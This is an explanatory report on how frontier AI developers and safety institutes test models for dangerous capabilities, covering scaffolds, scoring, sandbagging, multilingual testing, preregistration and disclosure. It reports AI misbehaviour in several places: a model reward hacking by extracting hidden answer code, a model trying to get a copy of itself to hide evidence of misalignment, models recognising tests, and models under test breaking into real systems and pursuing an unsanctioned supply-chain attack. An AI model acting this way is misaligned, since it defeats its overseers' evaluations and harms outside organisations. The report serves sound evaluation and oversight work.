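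Results also depend on the software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, which supplies tools, keeps track of earlier work and lets the model retry failed actions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work while preserving the relevant details. A simple, standard harness can still be the right choice for comparing models. AISI kept a simple scaffold and a 2.5-million-token limit for one series of measurements because, without the limit, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate how long a task they could handle. For claims about what a model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use.

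### When cheating raises the score

More effort can also produce scores that are too high, because a model may reward hack, which means getting credit by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task. Reward hacking has badly disrupted one of the best-known measures of ability, METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR runs each task six times, uses software and people to flag suspicious runs, and has several people review the flagged runs.

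For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was roughly 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking, it fell to about 6, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to score. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

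- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. This may be too low if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly.
- Leaving the cheating runs out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.
- Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours, although METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

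METR didn't consider any of the three robust, and the time horizon could have supported almost any conclusion. METR still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Discounting the cheating makes sense if testers want to know whether a model can do long research projects. It makes less sense for a cybersecurity threshold, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software is close to the ability being tested. Testers who throw out such runs should at least check whether the runs show a different danger.

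### When a result is only a lower bound

If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, testers should call it a lower bound on the model's ability, as both OpenAI and AISI recommend. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a threshold, but not that it falls short of one. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on time or steps can also cause this. If some of the successes came from cheating or from answers in the training data, the score may be above the model's real ability, so it isn't a lower bound.

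A developer can still learn from a score that keeps rising as the model uses more tokens. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt and 40% with 100 million, and specialists would start to worry at 60%. If every tenfold increase kept adding ten percentage points, the model would reach 60% at 10 billion tokens. The developer could then ask whether the relevant attacker could afford that many, and how soon lower prices or better tools might bring that score within reach. The trend might not hold, so the estimate is more a reason to leave a wide safety margin than a forecast.

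Repeated attempts also matter, so OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost of each success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average to succeed once. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 45 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. That is worrying if attempts are cheap and nobody notices the failures, but much less so if each failure alerts the target or uses up scarce materials.

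### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes the model does not deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. In April 2025 the Forum judged that unprompted sandbagging did not yet appear to be a significant risk. It said some current models had only a basic ability to manipulate results, and only when explicitly asked to. But it expected that later models might recognise when they were being evaluated. It said some developers had started cross-checking answers and analysing models' reasoning as a precaution.

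Some models now recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where it understood that a high score might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. The model may have had no inclination to underperform, or it may have realised that the testers were looking for underperformance.

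METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such overt behaviour. It would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Neither case shows a model hiding a dangerous ability, so the Forum's 2025 judgement may still be right. But it is harder to confirm when a model can tell it is being tested. A larger budget won't reveal much if the model is holding back. Reading its reasoning may help, provided the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training.

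### Testing in other languages

Most tests of CBRN and advanced cyber abilities are in English, but attackers may use other languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, from July 2026, gives two reasons why this matters. Some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, so a model tested only in English may appear to know less than it does. Safety training also tends to work less well outside English, particularly in languages with little training data, so a model may answer a request in another language that it would refuse in English.

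The evidence the Forum cites is mostly about weaker refusals. Testers who already use a low-refusal version of the model have dealt with much of that problem, at least when measuring capability. The Forum does not estimate how much dangerous knowledge English-only tests miss, which is a separate question.

For tests in other languages, the Forum considers translation from English insufficient. It wants native speakers to do the elicitation and specialists in the relevant risk to help design and grade the tests, though it acknowledges that few people have both skills. Uplift studies need baselines in the same language as the test, because a web search in one language may turn up much more than a search in another. Automatic graders also need checking. In joint testing led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, their grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages,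 most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

More than 7,000 languages are in use, so no developer can test them all in depth. The Forum suggests full testing for a few priority languages, chosen partly by where threats are likely to come from, and more basic coverage for others. It recommends a wider selection of languages when testing attempts to get round safeguards, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary customers speak. It also wants separate results for each language, since an average could hide a serious weakness in one.

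## How should an assessment be planned, documented and reported?

A large developer trains far more models than it could test in depth, so it has to choose which ones need testing and allow enough time for it. Afterwards, it has to act on the results and decide who may read them. The April 2025 report covers planning and staffing, while most of the Forum's advice on publication is in two earlier briefs.

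### Which models to test, and when

Some developers whose research groups work separately use a cut-off based on how much computation goes into training, though the Forum doesn't suggest a figure. Developers don't have to assess a model below the cut-off unless it has specialised abilities that deserve a closer look, for example because its training data is mostly biological sequences.

A cut-off based on computation would miss a model that achieves much more with the same amount of it. Research and assessment teams therefore often look at other signs, such as major improvements in the model's design, the kinds of input it handles, and whether the company plans to launch it in its most capable product line. If they expect the model to stay well below the frontier, they typically skip the full assessment. The Forum treats this early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk, although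 that evidence is partly a forecast.

Developers can check the forecast during training with what the Forum calls leading indicators. One is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. If a model gave every correct token in a set of virology papers a probability of 0.1, its perplexity on them would be 1/0.1, or 10. At a probability of 0.2 it would be 5, which suggests a better grasp of the material. Nobody can yet reliably predict real-world abilities from such gains, but a sharp break from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to investigate. If further tests confirm a dangerous ability, the developer may tighten security for the rest of training. The Forum adds that an unexpectedly low score may also need investigating, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

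According to the Forum, a relative assessment takes only days because most of it is automated. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, or longer if they need more experts or a threat simulation because of early findings. The Forum doesn't say how long a threat simulation takes, but in the Active Site trial the laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. If a developer discovers two weeks before launch that it needs a new trial on that scale, it will have to postpone the launch, rely on an older trial or add safeguards as a precaution.

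Testers also need time to think about the results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a disclosure standard for chemical and biological tests that would require developers to state, among other things, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. They regard a few hours or days as a sign of hurry, and say this has happened with past releases. In their model answer, the team has two weeks to discuss finished results. By that standard, a few days for an entire bottleneck assessment, the short end of the Forum's range, looks rushed.

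The right time to test also depends on the danger. People with few resources can usually misuse a model only once it is widely available, so the Forum lets developers leave tests for that risk until close to release. It wants earlier attention to three kinds of ability:

- acting autonomously, because the model might do something unexpected even in a controlled setting
- deceiving people, because this could undermine the assessment
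- helping sophisticated attackers, who might steal the model during training.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) likewise lists theft, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by autonomous systems as risks that can arise before public release.

Later events have supported the warning about autonomy. In July 2026 it emerged that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations' computer systems. AISI had an incident too, and in October 2026 it published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the target relies on).

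If the test itself creates the danger, running it earlier doesn't help unless testers have contained the model first. The Forum recommends isolated environments for threat simulations. For models that have made a big jump in capability, it says developers may also decide to limit access to essential staff and confirm that monitoring is in place throughout testing. After the incidents of 2026, there seems little reason to leave monitoring optional for any model that can act on its own.

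If early results suggest minimal risk, the Forum allows some limited release while testing continues. The developer might give the model to red-teamers and trusted partners, or cap how much each customer can use it. A developer may also put safeguards in place beforehand that are strong enough for whatever the tests might find, and finish the detailed assessment during a limited release. Being able to withdraw the model makes a limited release safer, but mainly for harms that build up gradually, because withdrawal comes too late if the first misuse is catastrophic.

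### Who tests and who decides

Most frontier developers keep the people who assess a model separate from the people who build it. For certain releases, some also appoint reviewers to check the methods and challenge the conclusions. The final decision may go to somebody outside the assessment team, so that the testers can judge safety without direct pressure from the project. The Forum says this decision-maker typically has the authority to stop a release or a training run, and formally accepts whatever risk remains. It warns that without a clearly accountable person, responsibility can spread across so many teams that nobody is responsible.

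These arrangements are sensible, but everyone involved may work for the same company, and the decision-maker has to balance safety against other priorities. An internal reviewer can catch a statistical mistake, but people outside the company cannot tell whether a reviewer objected and was overruled.

McCaslin and colleagues, half of whom worked at METR or the biosecurity group SecureBio, ask developers to go further by reporting notable disagreements about the results and explaining how they handled them. They also want an independent third party, such as a government institute, to see any details too sensitive to publish and vouch for them in the developer's public report. This would provide a check from outside the company, which the Forum's separation of duties does not.

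### Writing the plan down first

Some developers sometimes preregister an assessment, which means recording the questions, procedures, scoring rules and statistical analysis before it begins. This makes it harder to search the data for a welcome result or change the pass mark afterwards. But the Forum considers preregistration "sometimes" undesirable because testers often discover the flaws in an experiment only while running it.

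Government institutes give firmer guidance. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) describes preregistration as best practice. It has testers review and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start work with the model.

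The guidance suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets so that testers can fix problems without steering the test toward a result they want. Testers use perhaps two to five questions to see how the model behaves and 70–80% to adjust prompts and settings. They keep the other 20–30% unused until the final score. A 200-question test might have 4 questions for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the score.

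The drawback is a noisier result. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 46) ≈ 14 percentage points,

compared with about 7 points if all 200 questions counted. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and recommends calculating how many questions a test needs.

Holding questions back doesn't help if the whole test measures the wrong thing. Testers then have to change the plan, and McCaslin and colleagues allow them to change how they interpret results as long as they disclose the change. The Forum's reservation is therefore a good reason to allow amendments, but it does little to justify having no plan.

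A plan is most useful if it states which results would change the conclusion. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has them, because a multiple-choice test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. In another example, the developer raises the risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions. These include beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and improving novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.

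### What goes into the record

After a bottleneck assessment, the testers typically write a report. According to the Forum, it may include:

- how they chose the level of performance that would worry them, for instance from experts' scores or from a threat scenario
- why the model's performance does or doesn't remove a bottleneck
- limitations, such as weak elicitation or situations the tests might have missed
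- error margins or confidence intervals, since a small difference could change the judgement
- estimates of how the model's abilities might develop, which the Forum says to treat with caution.

In its April 2025 report, the Forum doesn't say who should read this document, so a developer could produce an excellent one and not share it.

NAAIMES recommends that testers record what they changed at each step of elicitation, why they changed it and what effect it had, including the settings they discarded. They should also keep complete logs and note the exact model version and the company serving it, because the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. With this record, another team can check whether the test was fair. NAAIMES also notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible, with evidence that the results are sound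 and carry over to real conditions.

But the network's guidance is narrower than the Forum's. It is written for outside evaluators and covers only computer-graded tests, so it leaves out uplift studies and most of the issues specific to autonomous agents. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so, like the Forum's guidance, it doesn't settle when a capability calls for safeguards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute suggests testers first work out which decision their work will inform and what results would change it.

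### Who may read it

Publishing an assessment lets other researchers check it, but it can also show attackers how a model could help them. The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sorts information about biological tests of AI models into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations and full results on public benchmarks |
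| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Detailed threat scenarios, in-depth methods, and how testers enhanced the model with software or further training |
| Private | The developer and others who need the information to act on it | Exploitable weaknesses in a particular model, private test sets, and training data that improves biological performance |

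The tiers are general recommendations, and an item may move from one tier to another depending on the results. A company would normally name the model it tested, for example, but not if that would direct attackers to a serious unfixed weakness. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months, it may share the details more widely.

Some experts told the Forum that a company should be more open when it claims a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to withhold. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is reasonable for any single model, but the public would learn least about the most dangerous ones.

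The Forum's rule is to share information only when there is high confidence that doing so won't cause harm. Canada's AI safety institute starts from the opposite default, which UK AISI summarises as a case for maximum transparency, with exceptions for things like hazardous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, treats good reporting as a prerequisite for meaningful oversight. Both approaches would withhold much of the same information, but in doubtful cases the Forum would withhold information that the Canadian institute would presumably lean towards publishing.

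Readers need to know how hard testers tried to elicit a model's capabilities before they can trust a low score. The Forum acknowledges that many experts want these details made public, but it put them in the trusted-network tier because there wasn't enough agreement on publishing them. It suggests that companies could still publish a rough outline, such as how many hours testers spent or whether the model had tools.

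Published test questions can end up in future models' training data. In its July 2024 brief, the Forum recommended publishing some of the questions or data and hiding the rest. Outside experts can then judge whether the test makes sense, while the hidden questions still measure ability rather than memory. This works only if the published questions resemble the hidden ones, so McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say how representative their examples are.

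### What three companies published

STREAM makes it possible to compare this advice with what companies do. McCaslin and colleagues drew up 28 criteria with feedback from 23 experts, including some at AI companies. The criteria cover:

- the threat each test relates to
- how testers built and graded it
- elicitation
- the model's results
- human or other baselines
- the conclusions.

A model report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The points measure only disclosure, so a company could get full marks for perfectly describing a badly designed test.

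The standard draws on the Forum's publications in several places, including its discussion of the danger of revealing too much and its use of human experts as a reference point. It differs from the March 2025 tiers on elicitation. For full credit, a company must describe its prompts, tools, computing limits and any extra training in detail, though it can give sensitive parts to a third party who vouches for them.

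In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, but only one did the first scoring of the Gemini report. All three authors then settled disagreements together. They also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment.

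Taking the best rating that any report achieved on each criterion, the researchers found that 8 of the 23 criteria were fully met and another 8 were partly met. Individual tests scored lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

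Details missing from a report could change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which showed progress but not how capable the model was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the virology comparison overstates the model's performance relative to the experts, because they had answered a harder version of the test.

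The o3 report shows how much the format of a test can matter. OpenAI gave o3 and an older model, o1, virology questions with one correct option each, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A developer relying on the easier version for a relative assessment would have seen no improvement. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, and OpenAI did disclose the format it used, but the report didn't explain how the format might affect the result.

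Every report missed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

The missing examples are harder to excuse than the thin accounts of elicitation. All three companies belong to the Forum, whose March 2025 brief had already recommended that public reports include one example question for each benchmark evaluation, with anything hazardous removed. The thin accounts were consistent with the brief, which recommends sharing elicitation details only within trusted networks, so following it more closely would not have fixed them. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing as much about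 elicitation as possible and having an independent party check the rest.

The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and the three researchers who scored the reports had helped write STREAM. The researchers looked only at chemical and biological benchmarks, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings. They chose three of the more detailed reports available, so the scores probably overstate how well the industry was reporting in spring 2025. They also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the scores are a poor guide to what companies publish now.

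Reed and colleagues assessed the companies' disclosures rather than the Forum's advice, so their findings are not an evaluation of the April 2025 report. Their paper cites the report once, for the idea that performance below human experts can help to rule out risk.
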